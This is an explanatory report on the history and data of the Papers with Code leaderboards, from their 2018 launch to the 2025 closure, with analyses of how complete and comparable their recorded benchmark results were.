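Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched the site in July 2018, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). Stojnic was chief executive of Atlas ML, the startup behind the site. Researchers and engineers from the University of Cambridge had founded the company. At first the site matched papers with code that implemented their methods, and KDnuggets' *State of Deep Learning and Major Advances* (2018) still described it that way in December 2018.

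Work on scores began in December 2018. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository for sota-extractor, the site's code for importing results, to 7 December. The leaderboards were online by 5 February 2019, when *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (Tian, 2019) reported more than 500 of them, over 950 tasks and 8,500 papers with code. Each leaderboard belonged to one task, so at most slightly more than half the tasks had one. The others probably included broad headings and tasks for which nobody had entered scores yet.

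By December 2019 the site had more than 1,500 leaderboards, 1,000 tasks and 18,000 papers, according to a blog post by Stojnic that Coursera cites. The number of leaderboards had tripled in ten months while the number of tasks had hardly changed, so most of the growth came from adding datasets to existing tasks. Neither Tian nor Coursera gives a total for individual results.

Stojnic's post announced that the site was joining Facebook AI, the company's research division. Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) confirms that the move took place in December. The founders wanted "to further accelerate our growth", as DevClass quotes them, and promised that the site would stay neutral, open and free. The site later grew to 9,327 benchmarks, according to Codesota, so at most about one in six of its leaderboards dates from before 2020.

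### Tasks, datasets, metrics and rows

The site organised its results in a hierarchy, which Papers with Code's *sota extractor* describes field by field. Each task contains datasets, each dataset has a results table, and each table has a list of metrics and a list of rows. The example below shows how the fictitious LarchNet would fit in.

| Level | Main fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name, description, subtasks, datasets, link to the original source | Image classification |
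| Dataset | Name, description, subsets, download links, papers to cite | CIFAR-10 |
| Results table | Names of the metrics, list of rows | Accuracy |
| Row | Model name; the paper's title, address and date; links to code and trained models; score on each metric | LarchNet, "Larch Networks for Small Images", 2014, 93.1 |

Datasets can have subsets, so contributors can keep two versions of a test separate. A table can also hold several metrics, so a paper that reports both top-1 and top-5 accuracy needs only one row. But the format stores task and metric names as ordinary text, so one person can enter "WER" and another "Word Error Rate", which is how StateOfTheArt.ai ended up with two columns for the same metric.

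The format has no field for notes like Benenson's. If a score came from combining many runs per image, the only place to mention it is the model's name. LarchNet's data augmentation would be left out for the same reason.

A row also lacks the name of the person who entered it, the date of entry and the list it came from. A task can carry a link to its original source, but when the tables under it combine several sources, the link doesn't show which one a row came from. The only date in a row is the paper's publication date, which is optional.

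The site later added some of the missing fields. Papers with Code's *Evaluation Table Models*, which documents a later programming interface, includes a date of evaluation, a link to an outside source such as a competition, a flag for metrics on which a lower score is better, and a flag for results that used additional training data. This last flag is off unless a contributor turns it on, so an unflagged row may belong to a system that used only the benchmark's own data or to one that nobody checked.

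### Importing older lists

The sota-extractor code had a scraper for each freely licensed list it imported. A scraper is a small program that reads a web page or file and converts the contents to a common format. Papers with Code lists six sources.

| Source | What it was | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| NLP-progress | Volunteer list for language tasks | MIT |
| EFF's AI progress data | Results that EFF's staff collected from papers and earlier lists | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
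| RedditSota | Volunteer list for all of machine learning | Apache 2.0 |
| SQuAD | Leaderboard of a question-answering benchmark with a hidden test set | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
| SNLI | Results page of a benchmark in judging whether one sentence follows from another | CC BY-SA |
| Cityscapes | Results of a benchmark in labelling the regions of an image | Not given |

The scraper for NLP-progress is part of NLP-progress itself. According to Papers with Code, it was added in January 2019 as pull request 186. Papers with Code also took SNLI results directly from the dataset's site, filling a gap that NLP-progress had left on purpose.

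These sources had very different safeguards. SQuAD's organisers computed scores themselves on hidden answers, while RedditSota's keeper relied on what readers sent in. After conversion, rows from both have the same fields, so a visitor can tell them apart only by opening the paper or looking up the original list.

Benenson's page isn't one of the six sources, but its results could still reach Papers with Code through EFF. An old MNIST score could have taken this route:

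1. LeCun and others report the error of a classifier in a 1998 paper.
2. LeCun, Cortes and Burges include it in the official MNIST table.
3. Someone adds it to Benenson's page, with a note in almost the same words as the official table.
4. Eckersley and Nasser merge Benenson's results into EFF's dataset in 2017.
5. The sota-extractor code converts EFF's dataset for Papers with Code.

The same error rate in all four lists is not necessarily strong confirmation, because perhaps only one person read the paper. If people miscopy one score in fifty, two people working separately from the paper will both get a given score wrong about once in 2,500 times. If the second person copies from the first instead, both lists will have the same wrong score once in fifty times, and comparing them will never reveal it.

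Overlap between EFF's list and the Papers with Code leaderboards is also weak evidence that either was complete, because one was a source for the other. They would overlap heavily even if both lacked half the literature. If two teams had searched the literature separately and found mostly the same papers, they would probably have found most of what there was.

Dates could also be copied from one list to another. The Papers with Code format has no way to mark a date as approximate, so the 1 July dates in EFF's MNIST results, which appear to be placeholders, would look like real publication dates once copied.

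A correction to one of the older lists did not automatically reach the copies. Someone had to run the scraper again and reconcile the new version with any changes people had made on the site in the meantime.

### Hand entry and open editing

According to Tian, most of the site's data came from its own annotation team. The site covered more than 60,000 papers by February 2019. The team had read the abstracts of over 1,600 of them, all from the last three months of 2018, and sorted them by task. Tian's statement covers all the site's data, including these task labels, so it doesn't show what share of the scores came from older lists. The dates of the sorted papers do suggest that the team started with the newest papers and that the site relied more on imports for older results.

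Visitors could edit the site too. Tian describes everything on it as "editable and versioned", which means that the site kept earlier versions of edited pages. Stojnic invited readers of Reddit's machine learning forum to help annotate papers. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) write in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* that authors could add their own results, and that other people contributed many of the entries. On NLP-progress, by contrast, most of the new rows in the Penn Treebank table probably came from the papers' authors.

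Two later additions reduced manual entry. The staff developed AxCell, a tool that extracts results from papers automatically. Organisers of outside leaderboards could also use the programming interface to send in a whole table and update it later. A table copied this way can include the address of the original, so its source is easier to trace than those of the 2019 imports. Each of its results also needs an evaluation date, which is optional for results that people enter one at a time.

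### Sotabench

In October 2019 the Papers with Code team launched sotabench, a service that measured scores by running researchers' code. Synced's *Sotabench* (2019) lists its eight benchmarks at the time:

- ImageNet for image classification
- COCO Minival for object detection
- three translation benchmarks, two from English to German and one from English to French
- WikiText-103 for language modelling
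- the development sets of SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 for question answering

The service was free, including the use of its graphics processors. Papers with Code's *ImageNet Dataset Examples* explains how to connect a model:

1. The researcher adds a short script to the model's GitHub repository, with a list of the software it needs.
2. The script loads the test images, which are already on the sotabench server, and runs the model on them.
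3. It passes the model's predictions to an evaluator, a piece of sotabench code that computes the accuracy.
4. The server stores the result and runs the script again whenever someone changes the repository.

Repeated runs could catch a change that accidentally made the model worse, but they took a long time for large models. To save time, Sotabench's evaluator computed a hash after the first batch of images, a short code that changes if the predictions change. If the hash matched the one from the previous run, the server treated the model as unchanged and reused the old score.

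Researchers could also give the paper's identifier and the model's exact name on the Papers with Code leaderboard. Sotabench then compared its own score with the published one. It allowed a margin of error that depended on the benchmark, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Each benchmark page ranked the tested models and listed the Papers with Code models that nobody had tested yet. The ImageNet page plotted accuracy against the number of images processed per second. Synced observed that the faster models tended to be less accurate and to match their published scores less often.

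Some Reddit users worried about cheating, and one proposed a system for reporting and reviewing suspicious entries. Synced replied that cheating would be unwise because anyone could read the code and spot it. Still, the worry was reasonable, because the example script for ImageNet loads every image together with its correct label, so an entrant could have submitted a script that returned the labels as its predictions. This was impossible on PASCAL's submission server because entrants never received the test labels.

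Sotabench also did not prevent researchers from tuning on the test set, because it used the public validation images of ImageNet and the public development questions of SQuAD. A sotabench score shows that the code produces the result, but not how many versions the researchers tried on the same data first. The SQuAD scores were not directly comparable with those on the official leaderboard, which came from hidden questions.

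Eight benchmarks were a tiny part of a site that had about 1,500 leaderboards two months later. According to Ecosyste.ms, the evaluation library eventually covered one more dataset, ADE20K, in which systems label the regions of a scene. Sotabench also needed working code, so it could do little to check the older results the site had imported, many of which came from papers without code.

The service seems to have faded out without an announcement. The last change to its evaluation library, on 20 March 2024, was probably routine housekeeping, since two of the team's other repositories on Papers with Code's GitHub page were last updated the same day. The date is therefore weak evidence of when the service stopped.

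### The closure in 2025

Papers with Code went offline on 24 or 25 July 2025. Codesota reports that visitors saw error messages and garbled text, and that nobody answered questions on GitHub. Meta, formerly Facebook, had given no notice.

Accounts differ on where the site's address led next. According to Codesota, it redirected within days to Trending Papers, a page of popular new research on Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models and datasets. The TIB, a German national library for science and technology, wrote in a blog post republished on home.social's *#papers-with-code* that visitors landed on the project's GitHub page. It added that Hugging Face announced on LinkedIn about a month later that it was building a successor with Papers with Code and Meta. Both accounts could be right if the address was redirected twice.

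Hugging Face's replacement, Trending Papers, linked papers to code but had no leaderboards at first. The company's separate leaderboards accepted only models that it hosted and that its software could run. This made the scores easier to reproduce but excluded results published without an uploaded model, which would include most of those in Benenson's tables.

Papers with Code was widely used, had a large sponsor and had publicly promised neutrality, but it still disappeared when maintaining it no longer suited the company. López-Moreno and colleagues therefore argue that journals and conference proceedings, rather than a company, should keep records of verified results. Independence doesn't guarantee upkeep either, since the volunteer-run lists, Benenson's page and NLP-progress, also stopped being updated, although both remained readable.

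### Surviving data and successors

Before the closure, Papers with Code published its data as files that it regenerated daily. According to an April 2025 Ecosyste.ms record, the GitHub repository for these files contained only a short page of links to the site's own server. The data therefore survived because people had made copies.

The fullest copy is probably Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, whose files date from the end of July 2025. It has five parts:

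| Part | Records |
|---|---|
| Papers with abstracts | 576,000 |
| Links between papers and code | 300,000 |
| Datasets | 15,000 |
| Methods | 8,730 |
| Evaluation tables | 2,250 |

The last number is probably a count of tasks, because the file format is a list of tasks with their datasets and results nested inside. That would explain why it looks far too small for a site with thousands of leaderboards. Codesota's figure of 5,628 datasets at the site's peak is only about a third of the archive's total and probably comes from an earlier count.

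The archive includes the evaluation tables but not the site's earlier states. López-Moreno and colleagues list the historical benchmark tables and the leaderboards among the information that is "not fully recoverable", which is right about the earlier states but too pessimistic about the scores. The Open Research Knowledge Graph, a public database run by the TIB, has an older, partial copy of the benchmarks, imported from Papers with Code in 2021.

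Several successors were active in 2026:

- In May, Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, launched a new site at a similar address, paperswithcode.co. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, counted about 3,000 evaluation results after the first week. AI adds the task labels, code links and scores to papers that people submit. Niels began with models that Hugging Face's own software library supports, so early coverage favoured recent work.
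- Codesota stores a publication date and a verification date for every score. It promises to publish only submissions whose code runs, but makes an exception for commercial models that outsiders can't download. It also republishes more than 1,500 results from the old archive, on over 140 datasets, as Codesota notes on its history page.
- Wizwand offers leaderboards with the date of the last update. Wizwand's *SOTA Extractive Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code* has 34 results for SQuAD 2.0, for example. Wizwand's *Open Source Licenses* credits the Hugging Face archive, so some of its rows may come from there.
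- OpenCodePapers and the Open Research Knowledge Graph also have leaderboards, and the TIB has asked researchers to add their results to the latter.

The copying that began with the older lists has therefore continued, and a 1998 MNIST result could now appear on a site that opened nearly 30 years later.

### Dating edits made before 2020

The website kept old versions of its pages, but each public file is only a snapshot from the day the site generated it, and it doesn't show when each row was added. Only Meta can provide a complete edit history, if the company kept the site's database.

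Part of the history of imported results can still be recovered. The sota-extractor repository stores the converted tables as well as the code, and its Git history keeps every saved version of them. A researcher can find the first version that contains a given row, which gives the date the row entered the repository. These dates start in December 2018 at the earliest, and the website may have displayed the row somewhat later. For language results, the history of NLP-progress goes back a further six months and also shows who proposed the row.

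Nothing similar exists for results that staff or visitors entered directly on the site. Two saved copies of the daily files would narrow down when a row was added, if it appeared only in the later one, but someone would need to have kept a copy from 2019. The Open Research Knowledge Graph's import is too late to help, because a row in it could have been added at any time up to 2021.

Removing every paper published after 2019 from the 2025 archive would not recreate the leaderboards of 2019. A 2015 result in the archive may have been on the site from the first day, or a visitor may have added it in 2024. The filtered leaderboards would therefore look more complete than the originals were.

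## How complete the tables were

No study appears to have measured what share of published results the volunteer tables contained at the end of 2019. The closest estimate concerns Papers with Code in 2022. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, calculated that the site covered about a third of the papers that had set a record on a sample of benchmarks. That figure is very uncertain, and how complete a table is can depend heavily on what is counted.

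### Four kinds of completeness

- Task completeness is the share of a field's tasks that a list covers. The ACL Wiki, for example, doesn't list sentence boundary detection.
- Benchmark completeness is the share of a task's benchmarks that have a results table. Benenson's site covered image classification but had no table for ImageNet.
- Paper completeness is the share of papers with eligible results on a benchmark that appear in its table.
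- Record completeness is the share of record-setting results that appear in the table. Benenson's MNIST table lacked the 2011 record of 0.27% error.

The invented example below shows how much paper completeness and record completeness can differ. Ten papers, listed in order of publication, report accuracies on one benchmark, and two volunteers keep tables of different lengths.

| Paper | Year | Accuracy | Record at the time | In the short table | In the long table |
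|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2012 | 80.0% | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2012 | 78.5% | no | no | yes |
| 3 | 2013 | 84.0% | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 2013 | 82.1% | no | no | yes |
| 5 | 2014 | 83.5% | no | no | yes |
| 6 | 2014 | 88.2% | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | 2015 | 86.0% | no | no | yes |
| 8 | 2015 | 87.9% | no | no | yes |
| 9 | 2016 | 90.1% | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | 2016 | 89.0% | no | no | yes |

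The short table lists only four of the ten papers, but it includes every record score, so a graph of the best score over time would be correct. The long table lists nine papers but omits the 2014 record of 88.2%. Without it, the 2015 results of 86.0% and 87.9% wrongly appear to be records, because the highest earlier score in the table is 84.0%.

Completeness also depends on which results count. *MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) recorded every experimental result in 43 language papers and found 3,568. An earlier dataset built from the same papers had 295, because it included only the best score of each paper's own methods on each benchmark. Most volunteer tables roughly followed the narrower rule. A table with all 295 results would be complete by that rule but contain only 8% of the scores in the papers. More than half of the 3,568 were baselines, and another 840 were variations on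 a paper's proposed method.

### Checking Papers with Code against the literature

Ott and colleagues estimated record completeness by sampling papers:

1. They chose 20 benchmark datasets at random from Papers with Code, ten for language and ten for vision.
2. On Google Scholar they found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited those datasets.
3. They read a random 365 of the citing papers and looked for results that were records when they came out.
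4. They found such results in 14 papers, or 3.84%. Applied to all 7,595 papers, that rate gives about 291 papers with records.
5. Papers with Code had records from 95 papers, and 95 is about 33% of 291.

The estimate depends entirely on those 14 papers. A 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 365 is about 2.3% to 6.3%, which corresponds to 175 to 481 papers with records, so coverage could have been anywhere from 20% to 54%.

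It's also unclear what the 14 papers represent. Ott and colleagues write that they looked for records that Papers with Code did not yet cover, but their calculation treats the 14 as a sample of all records. If the 14 included only records missing from Papers with Code, the total would be 291 + 95 = 386, and coverage would be about 25%.

Another problem may have made the coverage estimate of a third too low. To decide whether a score was a record, they compared it with the results on Papers with Code, which had gaps. Some of the 14 may therefore have been false records, like the 86.0% in the invented example. With fewer true records, the site's coverage would be higher.

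The sample included only benchmarks already on the site, so the estimate does not measure how many tasks or benchmarks were missing. It also combines papers from all years up to 2022, when the site had far more leaderboards than in 2019, so it cannot be applied directly to the 2019 tables.

Ott and colleagues cite a more favourable analysis by Koch and others. It found that the site covered the literature well, with some bias towards recent work, and that most of the missing papers had few citations. Both analyses could be right, since a paper can set a record on an obscure benchmark without attracting much attention.

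Many of the site's tables were very short. Of the 3,765 vision and language benchmarks that Ott and colleagues analysed, only 51% had results from three or more dates. In a later copy of the site's data, *LEGOBench* (2024) counted 70,559 results on 11,470 leaderboards, an average of about six each. Row counts don't show whether a table was short because few researchers used the benchmark or because nobody entered their results.

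A paper could also be on Papers with Code but missing from most of the tables where it belonged. *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022) mentions a paper that used the image and video datasets COCO, ImageNet, Kinetics and Cityscapes. The site listed it only under COCO.

*Efficient Performance Tracking* (Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed example, a 2018 paper by Xin and others with six main results. Four were for finding names of people, places and organisations in English, German, Spanish and Dutch text, one was for part-of-speech tagging, and one was for text chunking, which means dividing sentences into phrases. The paper's entry on Papers with Code lacked the German, Spanish and Dutch results and listed the chunking result under the wrong dataset, so only two of the six results were present and correctly labelled. Counting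 only the papers listed on the site would therefore overstate how much of the literature it contained.

### What extraction programs reveal about the gaps

Several research groups have written programs that extract results from papers. They test each program against an answer key, which lists the results it should find. Precision is the share of the program's results that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's results that the program finds. Neither measures how complete a volunteer table is, although the first groups used volunteer tables as their answer keys.

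The paper by Xin and others reports six results, but its Papers with Code entry has only three, one of them under the wrong dataset. A program that extracted all six without error would match only two of the entry's results, so it would score 33% precision and 67% recall when measured against the entry.

Hou and colleagues took their reference answers from NLP-progress. After making the names consistent and keeping only each paper's best result on each benchmark, they had 848 results from 332 papers. These results belonged to 168 leaderboards, one for each combination of task, dataset and metric, and only 77 had five or more papers.

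The program used two language models. One took a paper's title, abstract, table headings and sentences about the experiments, and predicted which of the 77 larger leaderboards the paper belonged to. The other selected a score from the bold numbers in the paper's tables. On 118 test papers, the program identified the right leaderboards with 60% precision and 73% recall. When the score also had to be right, precision fell to 11% and recall to 13%. Many of the errors arose because the software extracted tables incorrectly from PDF files, so the low precision and recall are not evidence of gaps in NLP-progress.

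Hou and colleagues also ran the program on 3,855 papers from three major language conferences between 2010 and 2015, and this test does suggest large gaps in NLP-progress. Only five of those papers were among the 170 from NLP-progress used for training, so the repository probably contained very few papers from those years. The researchers then checked the program's ten most confident predictions for each of ten leaderboards. About 46 of the 100 predictions were right, and most of the papers they covered were probably missing from NLP-progress. The test doesn't give a completeness rate, because many of the 3,855 papers would have had no results on the repository's benchmarks.

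The AxCell program came from Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020), in *AxCell*, a group that included Ruder and both founders of Papers with Code. They argued that entering results by hand was laborious and led people to omit or misreport them. AxCell avoids PDF files and reads a paper's LaTeX source, the text file from which the authors typeset it, in four steps:

1. It picks out the tables that contain main results or compare versions of the paper's method.
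2. It labels each cell that isn't a number as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, an earlier model or something else.
3. It matches each number to a leaderboard, using words from the table and the surrounding text.
4. It discards earlier models' results and uncertain matches, and keeps the best remaining score for each leaderboard.

On a subset of Hou and colleagues' data, AxCell had an F1 score of 25.8, compared with 7.5 for the earlier program. F1 combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. On 516 papers that people had labelled for Papers with Code, AxCell's precision was 37% and its recall 23%. That was too low for unsupervised use, so on the live site AxCell only assisted the people entering results. When an annotator pointed to a number in a table, AxCell suggested five leaderboards where it might belong.

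Annotators had found 5,406 results on 2,295 leaderboards in the 733 labelled papers. AxCell could use only leaderboards on a list of 3,445 that Kardas and colleagues had prepared in advance. That list included only 649 of the 2,295 leaderboards the annotators found, and those 649 accounted for 52% of the results. Some of the others may have been on the list under different names.

Şahinuç and colleagues built their own reference dataset, SciLead, because they considered the volunteer tables too incomplete. They chose popular leaderboards from NLP-progress, downloaded 43 of the listed papers and recorded the best results directly from them. The papers covered 138 combinations of task, dataset and metric. Only 62 of these combinations appeared in two or more papers, and 27 in three or more. A volunteer list that required several results before adding a benchmark would have missed most of the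 138.

GPT-4 Turbo, the best model tested on SciLead, extracted complete results with 56% precision and 55% recall. AxCell had 33% precision and 14% recall on the 36 papers with LaTeX source. Rebuilding the leaderboards from GPT-4 Turbo's results recovered all 27, with 70% of the correct papers but only 52% of the correct scores. Because the answer key came directly from the papers, these gaps are mainly due to extraction errors.

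By 2026, copying numbers from papers was no longer the main difficulty. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used six language models to extract results from ten papers about learning from networks of linked items. Excluding one dataset with inconsistent units, the values extracted by different models differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons.

Deciding which results belonged together was harder. Ritzert's program at first found 96% of the datasets for which the papers had results, but kept only 62% after rejecting results that might not be comparable. In the final test it had 99.2% precision and 63.9% recall, so nearly everything in its tables was right but more than a third of the eligible results were missing. The program also needs papers with source files on the preprint server arXiv, which has only about 80% of papers from three major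 machine learning conferences. If the same applies to papers in Ritzert's field, the tables would contain about 51% of the eligible results (0.80 × 0.64).

| Study | Papers tested | Source of the answer key | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 118 | NLP-progress | 11% | 13% |
| Kardas and colleagues | 516 | Labels made for Papers with Code | 37% | 23% |
| Şahinuç and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 43 | The papers themselves | 56% | 55% |
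| Ritzert | 10 | The papers themselves | 99% | 64% |

The programs clearly improved, but the exact differences between their scores mean little because the tests used different papers and rules. The averaging method also affects the scores. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025) repeated one of Şahinuç and colleagues' experiments in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*. Recall was 47.5% when they averaged the rates for each paper and 34.9% when they pooled all the results.

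People also disagree about what a paper contains. For *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), five annotators checked details that language models had extracted from 37 papers, such as the benchmarks and a sample result. They agreed with the extraction 89.3% of the time but with each other only 85.4%. Human answer keys are therefore imperfect too, so if a table seems to be missing a few percent of its results, the gap may only reflect different readings of the same papers.

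### Estimating the total from two lists

If two people have each listed the papers on a benchmark, the overlap gives an estimate of how many papers exist, including those on neither list. Call the lists A and B. If the two people searched independently, A should contain about the same share of B's papers as of all papers. The estimated total, N, is then

N = (size of A × size of B) / overlap.

As an invented example, suppose list A has 40 papers, list B has 50, and 25 are on both. Half of B's papers are on A, so A probably has half of all papers, and the estimated total is N = 40 × 50 / 25 = 80. Together the lists contain 65 different papers, which leaves an estimated 15 that neither person found.

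If B's compiler copied 15 of the shared rows from A, those rows are not evidence of an independent search. Without them, B has 35 papers and the overlap is 10, so the estimated total is N = 40 × 35 / 10 = 140. The estimated completeness of A falls from 50% to 29%, and the estimated number of papers on neither list rises from 15 to 75. This estimate of N may be too high, because B's compiler might have found some of the copied papers anyway. If they would have found five, N would be 40 × 40 / 15, or about 107.

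Two lists may not be independent even if neither copied from the other. Both compilers are likely to know the famous papers, which increases the overlap and makes N too small. If they divide the work, the overlap shrinks and N becomes too large. NLP-progress deliberately divided the work when it linked to other leaderboards instead of repeating their results. The two lists must also cover the same benchmark and years and use the same rules for which papers qualify.

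Copying makes the method unsuitable for comparing Benenson's MNIST list with LeCun's, or EFF's data with Papers with Code. A random sample of conference papers would be a better second list because it would be chosen independently of the first. A researcher could read the sampled papers, identify those with eligible results and count how many appear in the volunteer table. A large enough sample would avoid the main weakness of Ott and colleagues' estimate, which was its small number of records.

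### Results that arrived late

Some gaps are temporary. Singh, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Early Leaderboard Generation From Comparative Tables* that someone has to notice a new paper, verify its numbers and add them to the table. The 2011 tagger did not appear on the ACL Wiki until December 2012.

Delays in entering papers make the newest years seem to have fewer papers than they did. In another invented example, 100 eligible papers come out every year. Volunteers enter 40 by the end of the same year, bring the total to 70 by the end of the next and 90 by the end of the year after that, and never find the other ten.

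| Year of publication | Eligible papers | In the table at the end of 2019 | In the table at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 2018 | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| 2019 | 100 | 40 | 90 |

In the 2019 copy, research on the benchmark seems to have fallen by more than half in two years, although the amount of research did not change. The copy's best score for 2019 may also be too low, which would flatten the end of any trend fitted to the records.

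Ott and colleagues counted benchmarks as abandoned if they had no further results. The count was highest for 2021, which they attribute partly to their data ending in mid-2022. A benchmark would have looked abandoned if its next result had not been published or entered in the tables by then.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the last year or two. A better one is to compare saved copies of the same table and count how many results for a given year appeared later. The edit history of NLP-progress makes this possible.

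Automatic extraction can shorten the delay, but it leaves other gaps. Singh and colleagues' program collected comparisons from the tables in papers and used them to rank the papers. For a PASCAL benchmark in labelling image regions, it found 15 of the 26 papers on a human-curated leaderboard. The academic search engines Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar each returned seven of the 26 in their first 50 results. The program relies on tables that cite the papers they compare, which were rare in earlier years. The average arXiv paper had 0.18 citations in its tables in 2010 and 4.06 in 2017, so the program would miss more of the older literature.

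Later systems are also meant to keep tables current. *League* (2025) describes one that downloads papers on a topic up to a chosen date and builds a new leaderboard from them. Ritzert plans to add papers weekly and has found a few recent results that were missing from the Open Graph Benchmark's hand-maintained leaderboard.

Late results reach a table only while someone is still adding them. On Benenson's page, the gaps that remained in early 2016 became permanent.

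## Accuracy and comparability of the entries

In the surviving tables, few scores are miscopied, but many were obtained under different conditions. Suppose a volunteer enters LarchNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 91.3% when the paper reports 93.1%. Anyone who opens the paper can correct this transcription error. But if the volunteer copies 93.1% correctly, and LarchNet trained on a million outside photographs while the other networks in the table did not, the entry is accurate but not comparable with the rest. A reader can discover this only by finding out how the researchers obtained each score.

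### Checking scores against papers

The *Machine translation* page of NLP-progress has 25 entries for WMT 2014, a benchmark for translating news from English into German or French. Scores are in BLEU, where higher is better. Nine of them also appear in one of two papers from 2018. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov et al.) reports two of the nine as its own results and quotes six others for comparison. The ninth is in the abstract of *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, reprinted in the *Proceedings of the Third Conference on Machine Translation*.

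| System | Into | Score on NLP-progress | Score in the paper | Whose result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with back-translation | German | 35.0 | 35.0 | The paper's own |
| Transformer with back-translation | French | 45.6 | 45.6 | The paper's own |
| Transformer from the scaling paper | German | 29.3 | 29.3 | The paper's own |
| DeepL | German | 33.3 | 33.3 | Quoted |
| DeepL | French | 45.9 | 45.9 | Quoted |
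| Original large Transformer | German | 28.4 | 28.4 | Quoted |
| Original large Transformer | French | 41.0 | 41.0 | Quoted |
| ConvS2S | German | 25.16 | 25.2 | Quoted |
| ConvS2S | French | 40.46 | 40.5 | Quoted |

All nine entries agree after rounding. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they come from one page and cover well-known systems, whose scores readers are most likely to have corrected already.

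The years on the page are also correct, but the page omits most other details, including how the researchers calculated BLEU, which version of the test set they used, and whether a score comes from one model or several combined. For example, Edunov and colleagues combined six models for that year's translation contest, but the 35.0 comes from a single model.

Mistakes are easier to spot outside the score column. In NLP-progress' *Named entity recognition*, which covers finding names in text, a 2021 system called XLNet-GCN is listed with the paper title from the entry above it. *Classification datasets results* gives two papers an earlier year under CIFAR-100 than under CIFAR-10. The earlier years, ICLR 2014 and ICLR 2015, must be wrong because the conference takes place in spring and the papers date from 21 December 2014 and 19 November 2015. These dates come from Papers With Code 2, a community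 site that republishes the Papers with Code archive.

At least 21 papers from 2015 or earlier have CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results on both Benenson's page and Papers With Code 2. All 42 scores agree, although Papers With Code 2 usually rounds them to one decimal place. This is good evidence that scores were copied accurately from list to list, though not that the first person to record them read the papers correctly.

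The scores were preserved better than the conditions behind them. The later CIFAR-10 table lists fractional max-pooling only as "Fractional MP" with a score of 96.5, and omits Benenson's note about the 100 runs per image. It also dates a 2015 paper on generic feature extractors to October 2017, perhaps because someone posted a copy online then.

### Extra training data, augmentation and ensembles

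The top German entry on the translation page, from Edunov and colleagues, scored 35.0, while the original large Transformer, with nearly the same network design, scored 28.4. Most of the 6.6-point difference comes from additional training text. Edunov and colleagues used back-translation, in which a model translates sentences from the target language back into the source language, to create artificial training pairs from 226 million German sentences. In a smaller experiment, their system scored 30.9 when it trained on 5.2 million human-translated pairs and 34.5 when they added 24 million artificial ones.

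DeepL, a commercial translation service, is second with a score of 33.3. It was trained on private data, and the source for its entry is a press release. Even the older entries differ in training data, since the original Transformer used the 2016 edition of the benchmark's German data and ConvS2S used the 2014 edition. The page has no column for training data, so the only indication of what the top entry used is "BT" in the model's name.

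It's debatable whether back-translation counts as outside data. The German sentences came from the benchmark organisers' collection, and Edunov and colleagues emphasize that they used only benchmark data. A yes-or-no column would need a rule for such cases.

Papers with Code had a yes-or-no flag for extra training data, but the surviving flags are unreliable. For 11 of the 21 papers above, the flag in Papers With Code 2's CIFAR-10 table contradicts the one in its CIFAR-100 table. Using outside data on only one of the benchmarks is unlikely to explain this, because on CIFAR-100 the ten papers with the highest scores all have a "Yes" and the other 11 all have a "No". Someone probably set the flags in bulk without reading the papers.

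The flags also miss a case that Benenson's contributors caught. The paper on generic feature extractors is marked "No" on both benchmarks, although it used a network trained on ImageNet. These flags come from the 2025 archive, so some may have been added after 2019.

Data augmentation causes similar trouble because it can improve a score without any change to the network. On CIFAR-10, Papers With Code 2 lists DenseNet-BC-190 at 96.54%, and at 97.3% with mixup, a form of augmentation that blends pairs of training images. The scores come from different papers, so other training details may account for part of the 0.76-point difference. The model name makes the use of mixup clear, but the entry is also marked "Yes" for extra data, even though mixup uses only the benchmark's own images. Whoever set that flag may have confused augmentation with outside data.

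Readers can usually tell that a result comes from an ensemble only if the contributor said so in the entry's name. A 2017 paper on evolving image classifiers has two CIFAR-10 entries, "Evolution" at 94.6% and "Evolution ensemble" at 95.6%. If the contributor had entered only the second result and left out the word "ensemble", a reader would have attributed the 95.6% to a single network.

### Different test sets and splits

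Two entries for the same benchmark can be based on slightly different test sets. Post (2018) explains in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that WMT 2014 has two English–German test sets. The organisers found problems during the contest and removed about 10% of the sentences, which left 2,737. They later corrected and restored the missing sentences, for a total of 3,004. Many researchers didn't know this and didn't specify which version they had used, so a volunteer entering their scores in a table could not have recorded it.

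Correcting the labels in a test set can also change every score on it. CoNLL++ is a version of CoNLL 2003, a named entity recognition benchmark, with about 5% of the test set corrected. NLP-progress gives F1 scores for six systems on both versions.

| System | CoNLL 2003 | CoNLL++ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-KL | 93.85 | 94.81 | 0.96 |
| CrossWeigh + Flair | 93.43 | 94.28 | 0.85 |
| Flair embeddings | 93.09 | 93.89 | 0.80 |
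| BiLSTM-CRF + ELMo | 92.22 | 93.42 | 1.20 |
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 91.87 | 0.66 |
| LSTM-CRF | 90.94 | 91.47 | 0.53 |

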